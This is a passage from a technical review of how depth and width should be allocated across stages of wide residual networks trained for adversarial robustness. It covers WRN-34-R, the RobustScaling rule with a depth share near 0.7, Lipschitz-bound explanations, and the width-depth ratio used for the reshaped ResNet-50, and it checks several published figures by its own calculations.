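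The most likely reason for the failure is that both changes remove the same excess capacity from the last stage. Once that stage is thin, there is little left to cut, and the combined networks differ from 10-10-4 mainly in their extra blocks in stages 1 and 2, which brought no measurable gain.

Shihua Huang et al. (2023) describe this experiment as an unsuccessful attempt to find a compound scaling rule. All 25 networks kept a widening factor of 10 in the first two stages, so none traded width there for more depth. The result does not show whether a deeper, narrower network would be more robust at the same FLOPs.

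### Scaling width alone: WRN-34-R

After this failure, Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) scaled only the width. They kept five blocks per stage and multiplied the widening factors 10-10-4 by a number γ:

| γ | Widening factors | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.1M | 0.30G | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 5-5-2 | 4.3M | 1.21G | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1 | 10-10-4 | 17.1M | 4.80G | 87.00% | 54.99% |
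| 1.5 | 15-15-6 | 38.3M | 10.8G | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 20-20-8 | 68.1M | 19.1G | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The network with γ = 2 is WRN-34-R, which later papers use as the reference point for robust design. The γ = 0.5 network beats the standard WRN-34-10 with less than a fifth of the multiply-adds. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 2 quadruples the computation for a gain of only 0.36 points, nearly all of which comes before γ = 1.5. Smaller networks built by the same rule therefore perform almost as well as WRN-34-R with much less computation, which matters when other designs are reported to match it with far fewer FLOPs.

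Hanxun Huang et al. also cut the last stage of three other CIFAR-10 networks to about 40% of its channels. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 39.8% to 40.7% for VGG-11, an older design without shortcuts. It rose from 50.3% to 50.5% for DenseNet-121 and from 50.0% to 50.5% for a network found by automated search. These gains are small, but the modified networks also have fewer parameters. The modified DenseNet and the modified searched network have the same scores to two decimals under both AutoAttack and a Carlini-Wagner attack, probably because of a copying error, so one of the two results is doubtful.

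On ImageNet, Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) narrowed the last stage of ResNet-50 in the same way, then enlarged the whole network until it had as many parameters as the original. With the fast single-step training of Wong and colleagues, accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.5% to 31.1%. The enlarged network needs more FLOPs than the original, so the gain may come partly from the extra computation.

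### The 2023 grids and their ratios

Shihua Huang et al. (2023) ran larger grids. For depth, each stage could have 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks, which gives 343 networks of 16 to 70 layers. For width, each stage could have a widening factor of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 20, which gives 512 networks. They trained all of them with TRADES for 100 epochs and compared their accuracy under CW-40 at 8/255.

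The networks in the depth search were grouped by total depth and ranked within each group by robust accuracy. The top-ranked networks split most of their blocks evenly between the first two stages and had fewer in the third, while the worst had most of their blocks in the third. Averaging the top-ranked networks across all total depths, rather than taking the single best network, gave the ratio D1:D2:D3 = 2:2:1. The same procedure for width gave W1:W2:W3 = 2:2.5:1.

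The base channel count doubles from stage to stage, so the width ratio corresponds to channels in the ratio 2:5:4. The last stage is narrower than the middle one, as in 10-10-4. The depth ratio is much less extreme than 9-7-1, partly because every stage in the 2023 grid had to have at least two blocks.

Averaging is less sensitive to lucky runs than picking the single best run. It also assumes that the same proportions suit every size, and that the average of several good shapes is also good. Shihua Huang et al. later built networks with these ratios, so they could at least partly check the second assumption.

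In the grid searches, robustness correlates with both depth (Kendall's τ = 0.561) and width (τ = 0.220). These values come from the figure the paper cites for its statement that there are "no substantial correlations between network depth/width and adversarial robustness", so that statement needs correcting. Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs in which the larger network is more robust minus the share in which it is less robust. Ignoring ties, the network with more blocks was more robust in about 78% of pairs, and the wider network was more robust in about 61%. With hundreds of networks in each grid, neither correlation could plausibly arise by chance (calculated here).

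The depth correlation is substantial, and because FLOPs in the depth grid rise with the number of blocks, it is also a correlation between computation and robustness. The grids do support Shihua Huang et al.'s weaker claim that adding blocks or channels does not automatically improve robustness, and that networks with the same budget differ considerably in robustness depending on how they divide it.

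The lower value for width may mean that adding channels helps less reliably than adding blocks. The comparison is inconclusive because the two grids cover different ranges of FLOPs, and the total widening factor counts width in stage 3, where it tends to hurt, the same as width in other stages.

### The Lipschitz explanation

Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) use the Lipschitz constant to explain why a smaller last stage would help. This constant is the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for all pairs of inputs. If L is small, a small change to the image can change the network's outputs only slightly.

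Computing L exactly is impractical for large networks, so they use an upper bound. Each layer can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU never stretches anything. The product of the spectral norms over all layers therefore bounds L. Treating the weights as independent Gaussian values with standard deviation σ, they bound the expected norm of each layer and obtain

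$$L(f)\;\le\;\prod_{j=1}^{n}\Big(H_j\sqrt{c_{j-1}}+(H_j-s_j+1)\sqrt{c_j}\Big)\,\sigma_j$$

where layer j has input maps of H_j by H_j positions, filters of s_j by s_j, and c_{j−1} input and c_j output channels. More channels make each factor larger, and more layers add factors. Hanxun Huang et al. conclude that wider and deeper networks are potentially less stable, and that a good design balances this against the capacity that adversarial training needs.

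This bound cannot explain the results by itself, partly because it treats width in all stages alike. Reducing any stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 multiplies the bound's factor for nearly every layer in that stage by √0.4, about 0.63. Under the bound, thinning stage 1 or stage 2 should therefore help as much as thinning stage 3, but thinning the first two made the networks less robust.

The formula also ranks the depth settings wrongly. The 7-7-1 and 5-5-5 networks have the same number of layers, so σ cancels from the comparison if it is the same everywhere. The formula then gives 7-7-1 a bound about 130 times higher (calculated here), although that network was 1.5 points more robust. The bound is higher because the map size H makes a stage-1 layer count for more than a stage-3 layer.

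That dependence on H is questionable because the Gaussian result behind the formula requires independent entries, whereas a convolution's matrix repeats the same few weights at every position and is zero elsewhere. For random 3 by 3 filters with equal input and output channels, the norm should be about 6σ√c at any map size (calculated here). If the norm doesn't depend on H, the bound favours 7-7-1 after all.

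Depth raises the bound most, because the bound is a product over layers and grows exponentially with their number when the typical factor exceeds one. For residual networks, the factor for each block is one plus the product of the norms inside it. This is never below one, so adding a block never lowers the bound. Width has less effect, and almost none if σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√c, as it does under common initialization schemes. By this reasoning, a deep, narrow network should be less stable than a shallow, wide one.

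The evidence favours deeper, narrower networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared WRN-46-15 with the shallower, wider WRN-28-20 on CIFAR-10. The deeper network was 0.96 points more robust without additional data and 0.66 points with it. The comparison is close to fair, since both took about five hours to train and both have about 147 million parameters and 21 billion multiply-adds (calculated here). The 2023 search at fixed FLOPs, which arrived at a depth share of about 0.7, also favoured deep, narrow networks.

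A loose bound may be a poor estimate of the actual constant. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product of norms as potentially "overly conservative", because it holds for any activation with a slope between −1 and 1 and does not use the specific properties of ReLU. For random ReLU networks, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds whose gap grows exponentially with depth but only logarithmically with width, so such bounds are least informative about the deep networks in question.

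### Measured Lipschitz values

In addition to the bound, Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) measured an empirical Lipschitz constant. For each test image, they used PGD-20 to find a perturbed version, divided the change in the network's outputs by the size of the perturbation, and averaged the results over all images. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that such measurements on data approach the true constant from below. Huang et al. also measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not the prediction was correct.

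Reducing the depth or width of stage 3 lowered the empirical constant and raised stability, and the effect was clearer for width. The smallest network in the γ series had an even lower constant but lost too much clean accuracy to benefit. These results are consistent with a trade-off between stability and capacity.

Thinning stage 1 lowered the Lipschitz constant within that stage but not for the network as a whole. WRN-34-R, with its very wide early stages, had a higher constant in those stages than WRN-34-12, but its thin last stage brought its overall constant below that of WRN-34-12. Hanxun Huang et al. suggest that the last stage has a more direct influence because it is closest to the output.

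Stage 2 does not fit this explanation well. Thinning it lowered the constant of the whole network but did not improve clean accuracy, stability or robust accuracy, so a lower constant is not enough to make a network more robust.

The Lipschitz measurement uses the same PGD-20 attack as the robustness test, so a network whose outputs barely change under that attack will tend to do well on both. The constant also depends on the scale of the class scores, which does not affect the predictions. The measurements describe how the thinner networks behave under attack, but they do not establish that a lower Lipschitz constant makes them robust.

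### What a grid with one training recipe can show

Because every network in a grid is trained in the same way, any difference in their results comes from their shape, apart from random variation. The two studies used different losses (cross-entropy and TRADES) and different tests (PGD-20 and CW-40), so their agreement on a smaller last stage is also informative.

A fixed training recipe may suit some shapes better than others. Bello and colleagues found that in ordinary training the best dimension to enlarge changed with the number of epochs, and neither grid varied the length of training. Adversarial training can also cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls while the network continues to improve on the training images. In the evaluation by Hanxun Huang et al. (2021), WRN-34-R scored 55.35% under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint and 51.08% at the end of training.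 That 4.3-point drop is larger than the gain from 5-5-5 to 9-7-1. A recipe that prevents robust overfitting could change the ranking of shapes, especially if large last stages do badly because they overfit.

Recent work suggests that better training can improve robustness more than a better choice of depth and width. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adding a term that smooths the loss with respect to the weights raised PGD-20 accuracy from 51.70% to 56.05% without changing the architecture.

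They also trained networks that start with narrow blocks and gain channels during training. When growth followed a fixed order and ended at the standard shape, the smoothed network reached 56.52%. When a score decided which block to widen next, it reached 56.94% at nearly the same FLOPs, with 21% fewer parameters than the standard network. The lower parameter count implies that more of the channels went to the early stages, which is consistent with the grid results. The gain was only 0.4 points, though, and could be noise. The benefit of a smaller last stage may therefore shrink under stronger training, but one comparison on a small network is not enough to tell.

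The best depth setting in the 2021 grid, 9-7-1, uses the largest depth allowed in stage 1 and the smallest in stage 3, so a better one may lie outside the grid. Both studies used small images for these searches, and neither tested its whole grid with AutoAttack. Each grid varied only depth or only width, so the results can guide how to divide blocks or channels among the stages, but not how to split a given FLOPs budget between depth and width.

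## The fixed-FLOPs search that produced RobustScaling

Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) found no gain from combining good depth settings with good width settings. Shihua Huang et al. (2023) fixed the network's FLOPs, so adding blocks meant making the layers narrower. They searched for the split between depth and width that gave the highest robust accuracy, and turned the result into a rule they call RobustScaling.

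### Depth and width under one budget

An ordinary WRN block with widening factor W takes about 4.72 million × W² multiply-adds, whichever stage it is in. The whole network therefore needs about

$$F\;\approx\;4.72\times10^{6}\,\big(D_1W_1^2+D_2W_2^2+D_3W_3^2\big)$$

multiply-adds, where D₁ to D₃ are the numbers of blocks in the three stages and W₁ to W₃ their widening factors. Halving every widening factor cuts the cost of each block to a quarter, so the same budget allows four times as many blocks.

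To describe where a network lies on this scale, Shihua Huang et al. define the depth share as

$$r_D=\frac{D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{total}}+W_{\text{total}}}$$

D_total is the total number of blocks in the network, and W_total is the sum of the three widening factors. A higher r_D means a deeper and narrower network. The standard networks have low values. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its r_D is 0.29. WRN-70-16 has 33 blocks and widening factors that add up to 48, so its r_D is 0.41.

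The stage splits stayed fixed at the values from the earlier grid searches, 2:2:1 for depth and 2:2.5:1 for width. With these splits, the budget and r_D determine all six depths and widths. The following table shows the formula's results for 5 GFLOPs (5 billion multiply-adds), rounded to whole numbers.

| r_D | Depths | Widening factors | Convolutional layers | Multiply-adds after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
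| 0.3 | 4-4-2 | 9-12-5 | 24 | 4.5G |
| 0.5 | 8-8-4 | 7-9-4 | 44 | 5.2G |
| 0.7 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 74 | 5.2G |
| 0.9 | 34-34-17 | 3-4-2 | 174 | 4.3G |

Rounding the widening factors to whole numbers changes the FLOPs most at the two ends of the sweep, by 10% or more. A sweep that uses only whole factors can therefore match the FLOPs budget only roughly there.

### The sweep from 0.3 to 0.95

Shihua Huang et al. varied r_D from 0.3 to just under 0.95 at two budgets, 5 and 20 GFLOPs, and measured accuracy under CW-40 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They used the same 100-epoch TRADES recipe as in the grid searches. The longer 2022 version of the paper lists a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, cut tenfold after 75 epochs and again after 90.

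At both budgets, robust accuracy rose steadily with r_D, peaked at an r_D of about 0.7 and then fell quickly. The results are plotted as fitted curves with 95% confidence bands, on vertical axes that run from 52% to 55% at 5 GFLOPs and from 54.2% to 56.2% at 20 GFLOPs. The choice of r_D therefore changes robust accuracy by at most about three points at the smaller budget and two at the larger.

An effect of that size would be well above the noise, since the CW-40 accuracy of the four standard WRNs had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.33 points over three training runs. The exact position of the peak is less certain. A smooth curve is nearly flat at its top, so values of r_D close to 0.7 must give similar accuracy, and a confidence band around the curve is not a confidence interval for the location of its maximum. Small changes in r_D also change the network's shape considerably. At 5 GFLOPs,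 an r_D of 0.65 gives about 30 blocks and an r_D of 0.75 gives about 41 (calculated here). The sweep is therefore good evidence that a robust network should be much deeper and narrower than WRN-28-10, but weak evidence for any particular number of blocks.

Shihua Huang et al. present the rule as an empirical finding and hope that theory will follow. They do not explain why robustness falls beyond 0.7. The layers may become too narrow. At a share of 0.9, the 5-GFLOP network has only 48 channels in its first stage, compared with 160 in WRN-28-10. Alternatively, a network with well over a hundred layers may need more than 100 epochs of training. Bello and colleagues found that longer ordinary training favoured deeper networks, and if adversarial training behaves the same way, a longer schedule would move the peak above 0.7. Repeating the sweep with more epochs would help distinguish the two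 explanations.

### The rule as an algorithm

RobustScaling takes a target number of FLOPs and returns a depth and a widening factor for each stage:

1. Set the depths in the ratio D₁:D₂:D₃ = 2:2:1 and the widening factors in the ratio W₁:W₂:W₃ = 2:2.5:1.
2. Set r_D to 0.7, so that total depth and total widening factor are in the ratio 7:3.
3. Solve for the one remaining unknown so that the network's FLOPs match the target.
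4. Round everything to whole numbers.

For a 5-GFLOP network, the first two steps give

$$\frac{5D_3}{5D_3+5.5W_3}=0.7\quad\Rightarrow\quad D_3\approx 2.57\,W_3$$

The sum in the cost formula becomes 2D₃(2W₃)² + 2D₃(2.5W₃)² + D₃W₃², which is 21.5·D₃W₃², or about 55.2·W₃³. The network therefore needs about 0.26 billion × W₃³ multiply-adds. Setting this equal to 5 billion gives W₃ ≈ 2.68 and D₃ ≈ 6.87, and the ratios supply the rest:

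| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, exact | 13.7 | 13.7 | 6.9 |
| Depth, rounded | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Widening factor, exact | 5.4 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| Widening factor, rounded | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The rounded numbers match those of the published WRN-A1 exactly. The block formulas give 5.2 billion multiply-adds and 19 million parameters for this network. Accounting for the smaller first block of each stage lowers these figures to 5.08 billion and 18.7 million.

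WRN-A1 thus uses about as much computation as WRN-28-10 but has about half the parameters. Its stage 1 takes 32% of the multiply-adds, stage 2 takes 62% and stage 3 only 6%, whereas WRN-28-10 divides them almost equally. The rule gives the first two stages the same number of blocks, but stage 2 uses about twice as many multiply-adds because its widening factor is larger and the number of multiply-adds grows with the square of that factor.

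Because the cost grows as W₃³, each doubling of the budget raises both depth and width by the cube root of 2, or about 26%. Shihua Huang et al. list four networks, each with about twice the FLOPs of the one before. Parameters, multiply-adds and r_D in this table are calculated from the published shapes.

| Network | Depths | Widening factors | Channels | r_D | Parameters | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
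| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 80-224-192 | 0.70 | 18.7M | 5.1G |
| WRN-A2 | 17-17-8 | 7-9-4 | 112-288-256 | 0.68 | 38.3M | 10.8G |
| WRN-A3 | 22-22-11 | 8-11-5 | 128-352-320 | 0.70 | 75.2M | 20.2G |
| WRN-A4 | 27-28-13 | 10-14-6 | 160-448-384 | 0.69 | 147M | 40.4G |

Rounding makes r_D vary between about 0.68 and 0.70, but the sweep locates the peak too roughly for this difference to matter. Rounding also puts WRN-A2 about 8% over its 10-GFLOP target.

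Rounding the equation's solutions to the nearest whole number reproduces WRN-A1 but none of the other three networks. For 40 GFLOPs it gives depths of 27-27-14 and widening factors of 11-13-5, while the published network has 27-28-13 and 10-14-6. No depth or widening factor in any of the networks differs by more than one, and the paper does not state how it rounds. Copying the published shapes is therefore a more reliable way to rebuild the networks than solving the equation again. The code is public under the MIT licence, according to the repository's Ecosyste.ms index entry, *zhichao-lu / robust-residual-network*.

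### WRN-A networks and RobustResNets

Each of the four arrangements has two versions. WRN-A1 to WRN-A4 use the ordinary WRN block with two 3 by 3 convolutions. RobustResNet-A1 to RobustResNet-A4 have the same number of blocks in each stage as the corresponding WRN, but use a redesigned block that Shihua Huang et al. call RobustResBlock.

The redesigned block is a bottleneck, in which a 1 by 1 convolution reduces the number of channels, 3 by 3 convolutions process the reduced set, and a second 1 by 1 convolution expands it again. The block divides the reduced channels into eight parts and processes them in sequence, so that each part also receives the result of the previous one. The 3 by 3 convolutions are grouped as in ResNeXt, with four groups. The block ends with a squeeze-and-excitation module, which averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen or weaken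 entire channels. Adding this module in the usual way lowered robustness in tests, so the redesigned block gives it its own shortcut.

They measured what each change contributes in a large network with 11 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16, at about 39 GFLOPs and 262 to 270 million parameters throughout:

| Block | CW-40, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary block | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck | 55.07% |
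| + grouped convolutions | 55.53% |
| + eight parts in sequence | 56.94% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation with shortcut | 57.78% |

The total gain of 3.3 points is larger than the gap between the best and worst results in the r_D sweep at 20 GFLOPs. Comparing a RobustResNet with a standard WRN therefore mixes the effect of the scaling rule with a possibly larger effect of the block, and only the WRN-A networks test the rule alone.

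Shihua Huang et al. report 19.2 million parameters and 5.11 GFLOPs for RobustResNet-A1, close to the values calculated for WRN-A1. But the same widening factor gives the two networks different numbers of channels. In stage 1, a factor of 5 means 80 channels in WRN-A1. In RobustResNet-A1 it means 320 channels between blocks and, judging by the pattern of the other stages, 160 inside them. (The paper's supplement lists 80 for the 3 by 3 convolutions of this one stage, which is probably a misprint.) The redesigned block can have more channels at about the same size because splitting and grouping leave few parameters in its 3 by 3 convolutions. If c is the number of channels in the corresponding WRN stage, the redesigned block has about 17.5c² parameters and the ordinary one has 18c². Roughly nine tenths of the redesigned block's parameters are in its 1 by 1 convolutions (calculated here).

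### Objections to the depth share as a measure

The depth share, r_D, adds the number of blocks to the sum of the widening factors, which are multiples of an arbitrary base width. In these networks the base is 16 channels in stage 1 and doubles at each later stage. With a stage-1 base of 32, WRN-A1 would have the same layers, but its widening factors would be 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5, and its r_D would rise from 0.70 to 0.82. With a base of 64, the number of channels in the first stage of many ImageNet networks, r_D would be 0.90. Keeping the base at 16 but counting convolutions instead of blocks also gives 0.82.

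The value 0.7 therefore applies only to the base of 16 and the two-convolution block. Sweeping the balance between depth and width at fixed FLOPs works for other architectures too, but the constant has to be found again for each one. This limits the claim by Shihua Huang et al. that RobustScaling can scale any architecture, including VGG and DenseNet. Even the RobustResNets reuse a ratio chosen for the ordinary block.

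*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids part of this problem by counting width in channels. It also trades depth against width, but for a fixed number of parameters. Its supplement, *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, objects that RobustScaling fixes its ratio only for WRNs with three stages, and that nobody knew how to extend it to the four-stage networks common on ImageNet. The objection is sound, because r_D combined with three-part stage splits leaves the size of a fourth stage undefined. Shihua Huang et al. compared scaling rules only on CIFAR-10, but some of their block experiments used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes, so the supplement is not quite right that they explored only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

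### Stage splits outside the range of the grids

Shihua Huang et al. chose the stage splits before the sweep and did not search again for the best split in deep, narrow networks. The depth grid had at most 11 blocks per stage, but even WRN-A1, the smallest of the four RobustScaling networks, has 14 in each of its first two stages. All four therefore lie outside the grid that produced their depth ratio. WRN-A1 also lies outside the width grid, because its last stage has a widening factor of 3 and the smallest in the grid was 4.

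Another weakness of the width ratio is that the ranking compared networks with the same total widening factor, which do not all need the same FLOPs. At equal depth in every stage, a network with widths in the ratio 2:2.5:1 needs about 12% more multiply-adds than one with the same total divided equally among the stages (calculated here). That extra computation may explain some of the uneven networks' advantage. The depth ranking does not have this problem, because a block needs the same FLOPs in every stage when the widths are equal.

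For a small network, Shihua Huang et al. report that compound scaling is about two points more robust under CW-40 than scaling depth alone and about one point more than scaling width alone. These differences do not isolate the effect of the depth share, because the splits also change. The depth-only networks use the 2:2:1 depth split with equal widths, and the width-only networks use the 2:2.5:1 width split with equal depths, while the compound network uses both splits. The sweep is a cleaner test because it varies r_D with both splits fixed.

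In *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024) criticize the RobustResNet rules more generally, calling them heuristic and arguing that no single set of ratios suits every attack and budget. They instead use a reinforcement-learning agent to decide how much depth and width to keep in each stage of a large WRN, given the dataset, the attack and the budget. They report that the resulting networks have higher robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet than RobustResNet-A3 and -A4. When the attack was AutoAttack, the agent kept more of the first two stages and cut more of the last, which matches the direction of the fixed splits but not their exact values.

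The agent's advantage does not show that 0.7 is the wrong depth share. The agent also decides, stage by stage, whether to use the redesigned block and where to reduce the image resolution, and those choices may explain the advantage. Its training signal is also noisy, because Wang and colleagues score each candidate on 256 images. At a robust accuracy of 20%, sampling alone gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points (calculated here).

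### Two budgets, one recipe and fixed FLOPs

RobustScaling assumes that the best depth share is the same at every budget, based on a peak near 0.7 at both 5 and 20 GFLOPs. These budgets differ by only a factor of four, which is too little to rule out a slow drift. If the best depth grew as the 0.4 power of the FLOPs and the best width as the 0.3 power, instead of both growing as the cube root, a share of 0.70 at 5 GFLOPs would become 0.73 at 20 GFLOPs (calculated here). Both values would count as "approximately 0.7", but the error from assuming a fixed share would grow at budgets far above 40 GFLOPs.

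The sweep also used only one dataset and one training recipe. Shihua Huang et al. have a stronger recipe, which trains for 400 epochs and averages the network's parameters during training, but they applied it to finished networks and did not use it to choose r_D. In their experiments on activation functions, smooth activations mostly failed to improve on ReLU with the 100-epoch recipe, but SiLU gave a clear gain with the stronger one. The best depth share could also depend on the recipe.

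The search held only FLOPs fixed, but as long as the stage splits do not change, a WRN's parameters and FLOPs both grow in proportion to D₃W₃². Networks with equal FLOPs in the sweep therefore have nearly equal parameter counts, apart from rounding, and the peak at 0.7 holds for both measures. This partly supports the 2022 version's statement that the rule works with any measure of complexity and uses FLOPs only as an illustration. However, a search over stage splits at equal parameter counts might have made the last stage even smaller, because blocks in stage 3 have the most parameters.

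Dollár and colleagues found that running time tracks the number of values the convolutions output more closely than it tracks FLOPs. At fixed FLOPs, a deeper, narrower network outputs more of these values. WRN-A1 outputs about 1.8 times as many as WRN-28-10 (calculated here), so it probably takes considerably longer to train even though the two need nearly the same number of multiply-adds. A sweep at equal training time would have favoured a lower depth share.

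## Random sampling of network shapes on ImageNet: the width-depth ratio

RobustScaling's splits cover only three stages, but a typical ImageNet network has four, so Peng and colleagues looked for a rule that works with any number of stages. They searched on ImageNet instead of CIFAR.

Even with a fourth number added, the CIFAR splits might not suit ImageNet. A CIFAR network's first stage works at the full 32 by 32 resolution, while an ImageNet network first shrinks a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56, and its four stages work at 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels a side. The best division of blocks also looks different. In *RobArch*, an earlier study by seven of the same authors, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 22 four-stage variants of ResNet-50 with the same channels and roughly the same number of parameters, but different depths. The most robust had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages. Its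 last stage is small, as on CIFAR, but its first three stages get steadily deeper, whereas RobustScaling gives the first two equal depth.

### The formula and the sampling experiment

For a network with n stages, the width-depth ratio is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{W_1}{D_1}+\frac{W_2}{D_2}+\dots+\frac{W_{n-1}}{D_{n-1}}\right)$$

where D_i is the number of blocks in stage i and W_i is the number of channels in that stage's 3 by 3 convolutions. A low ratio means a deep, narrow network.

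The sum leaves out the last stage because Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) had found that shrinking it improves robustness. Including it would also distort the average, because a last stage with one block and 270 channels has a ratio of 270, while the other stages have values near 10. Because the sum omits the last stage, the ratio doesn't limit that stage's size, and a designer needs a separate rule to keep it small.

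Peng and colleagues sampled random shapes with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks and up to 1,000 channels per stage, at about the size of ResNet-50 (26 million parameters). They trained the networks on ImageNet with the fast single-step method of Wong and colleagues and tested them with PGD-10, a ten-step attack, at perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Clean and robust accuracy both tended to fall as the width-depth ratio rose, but when the ratio was close to zero, training became unstable and robustness was also poor. They took the most accurate 10% of networks at each attack limit and called the range of ratios common to all three groups, 7.5 to 13.5, optimal.

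As a check, they compared the errors of networks inside and outside the range and found lower errors inside. But they had used the same networks to define the range, so the comparison was bound to favour it. They do not state how many shapes they sampled, so it is hard to judge how precise the two limits are.

The number of stages may also account for part of the trend. In RobArch, the best four-stage network reached 33.3% accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, the five-stage networks reached 26% to 30%, and the only six-stage network reached 20%. The five- and six-stage networks had very few blocks in their wide later stages, so their ratios were high. If the random sample followed the same pattern, some of the apparent harm from a high ratio came from having too many stages.

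### ResNet-50 before and after

The published figures for ResNet-50 and its modified version, Ra ResNet-50, give these ratios:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average of stages 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, blocks | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | |
| ResNet-50, channels | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | |
| ResNet-50, ratio | 21.3 | 32.0 | 42.7 | left out | 32.0 |
| Ra ResNet-50, blocks | 5 | 8 | 13 | 1 | |
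| Ra ResNet-50, channels | 36 | 72 | 140 | 270 | |
| Ra ResNet-50, ratio | 7.2 | 9.0 | 10.8 | left out | 9.0 |

The channel counts listed for Ra ResNet-50 are probably half the real ones. A bottleneck network with 36-72-140-270 channels would have fewer than 10 million parameters (calculated here), not 26 million. Doubling the counts to 72-144-280-540 brings the calculated size to 26 million. The list seems to count the channels of only one group, since RobArch networks split each 3 by 3 convolution into two groups, and the channels listed for the largest Ra network on ImageNet are exactly half of those in the largest RobArch network.

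By the paper's definition, the ratio of Ra ResNet-50 is then about 18, outside the recommended range. If Peng and colleagues also counted channels per group in the random samples, the final networks do fit the rule, but the range in full channels is 15 to 27. ResNet-50 has ungrouped convolutions, so its ratio is 32 either way. The reshaped network is still deeper and narrower than ResNet-50, but the difference is much smaller than that between the published ratios of 32 and 9. The factor of two between the two ways of counting matters when applying the rule to ordinary, ungrouped blocks.

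### How much the new shape contributes

Peng and colleagues applied their changes to ResNet-50 one after another, using fast training throughout. They trained each version three times and evaluated each trained network three times. The standard deviations under PGD-10 at 4/255 were between 0.10 and 0.31 points.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10 at 4/255 | Gain under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
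| ResNet-50 | 25.7M | 56.05% | 30.59% | – |
| + new depths and channels | 25.8M | 57.85% | 33.87% | +3.28 |
| + new stem | 25.9M | 58.00% | 34.90% | +1.03 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2M | 60.22% | 36.43% | +1.53 |
| + SiLU instead of ReLU | 26.2M | 62.02% | 39.65% | +3.22 |

The new stem has 96 channels instead of 64, and one of its two downsampling steps moves to the first block. Reshaping accounts for 3.28 of the 9.06 points gained, about as much as changing the activation.

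These shares depend on the order of the steps. When each change is applied alone to ResNet-50, squeeze-and-excitation adds 2.05 points, SiLU adds 3.48, and the two stem changes add 2.49 and 1.47. With reshaping included, the separate gains sum to 12.8 points, more than the combined gain of 9.06, so the changes partly overlap. Reshaping came first, so it received full credit for any overlap. The reshaping step also seems to include the switch to grouped convolutions. In RobArch, the new depths alone raised ResNet-50 from 30.43% to 33.33%, and grouping with adjusted channels brought it to 33.94%.

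Squeeze-and-excitation helped here in its ordinary form, although Shihua Huang et al. (2023) had found that it lowered robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they used a reduction ratio (the factor by which the module narrows its inner layer) of 4, whereas Shihua Huang et al. used 16. However, Peng and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 check weakens this explanation, because the module still raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by half a point with a ratio of 16.

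### Equal parameters, unequal FLOPs

Peng and colleagues held only the number of parameters roughly constant. Their paper, its supplement and the repository README list parameter counts but no FLOPs. *RobArch* justifies holding parameters fixed by arguing that extra capacity alone can improve robustness, an argument that also applies to computation.

The new depths raise ResNet-50's computation from 4.1 to about 6.5 billion multiply-adds (calculated here) at the same parameter count. Apart from the first block of each stage, every block needs about 0.22 billion multiply-adds, but a stage 4 block has 64 times as many parameters as a stage 1 block. Removing two blocks from stage 4 saves 8.9 million parameters, enough for thirteen new blocks in the first three stages, so the network grows from 16 blocks to 27.

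A comparison with ResNet-101 suggests that most of the gain comes from this extra computation. With the same fast training, ResNet-101 reaches 33.90% under PGD-10 at 4/255, and the reshaped ResNet-50 reaches 33.87%. ResNet-101 has 45 million parameters and needs 7.8 billion multiply-adds, compared with about 6.6 billion for the reshaped network. Interpolating between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on a logarithmic scale of FLOPs gives about 33.0% at 6.6 billion. By this rough estimate, less than one of the 3.28 points remains at equal FLOPs. The new shape saves many parameters, but it is only slightly better than ordinary deepening for the same amount of computation.

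The RobArch depth experiment supports the same conclusion. Among its 22 four-stage networks, the number of blocks, and hence the FLOPs, correlates with robust accuracy at 0.77, and a straight-line fit predicts a gain of 1.7 points from 16 to 27 blocks (calculated here). Block placement matters too. The networks with depths 5-8-13-1 and 2-12-12-1 both have 27 blocks and nearly the same parameter counts and FLOPs, but the second reached only 31.45% robust accuracy, 1.9 points less than the first.

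### Results under AutoAttack

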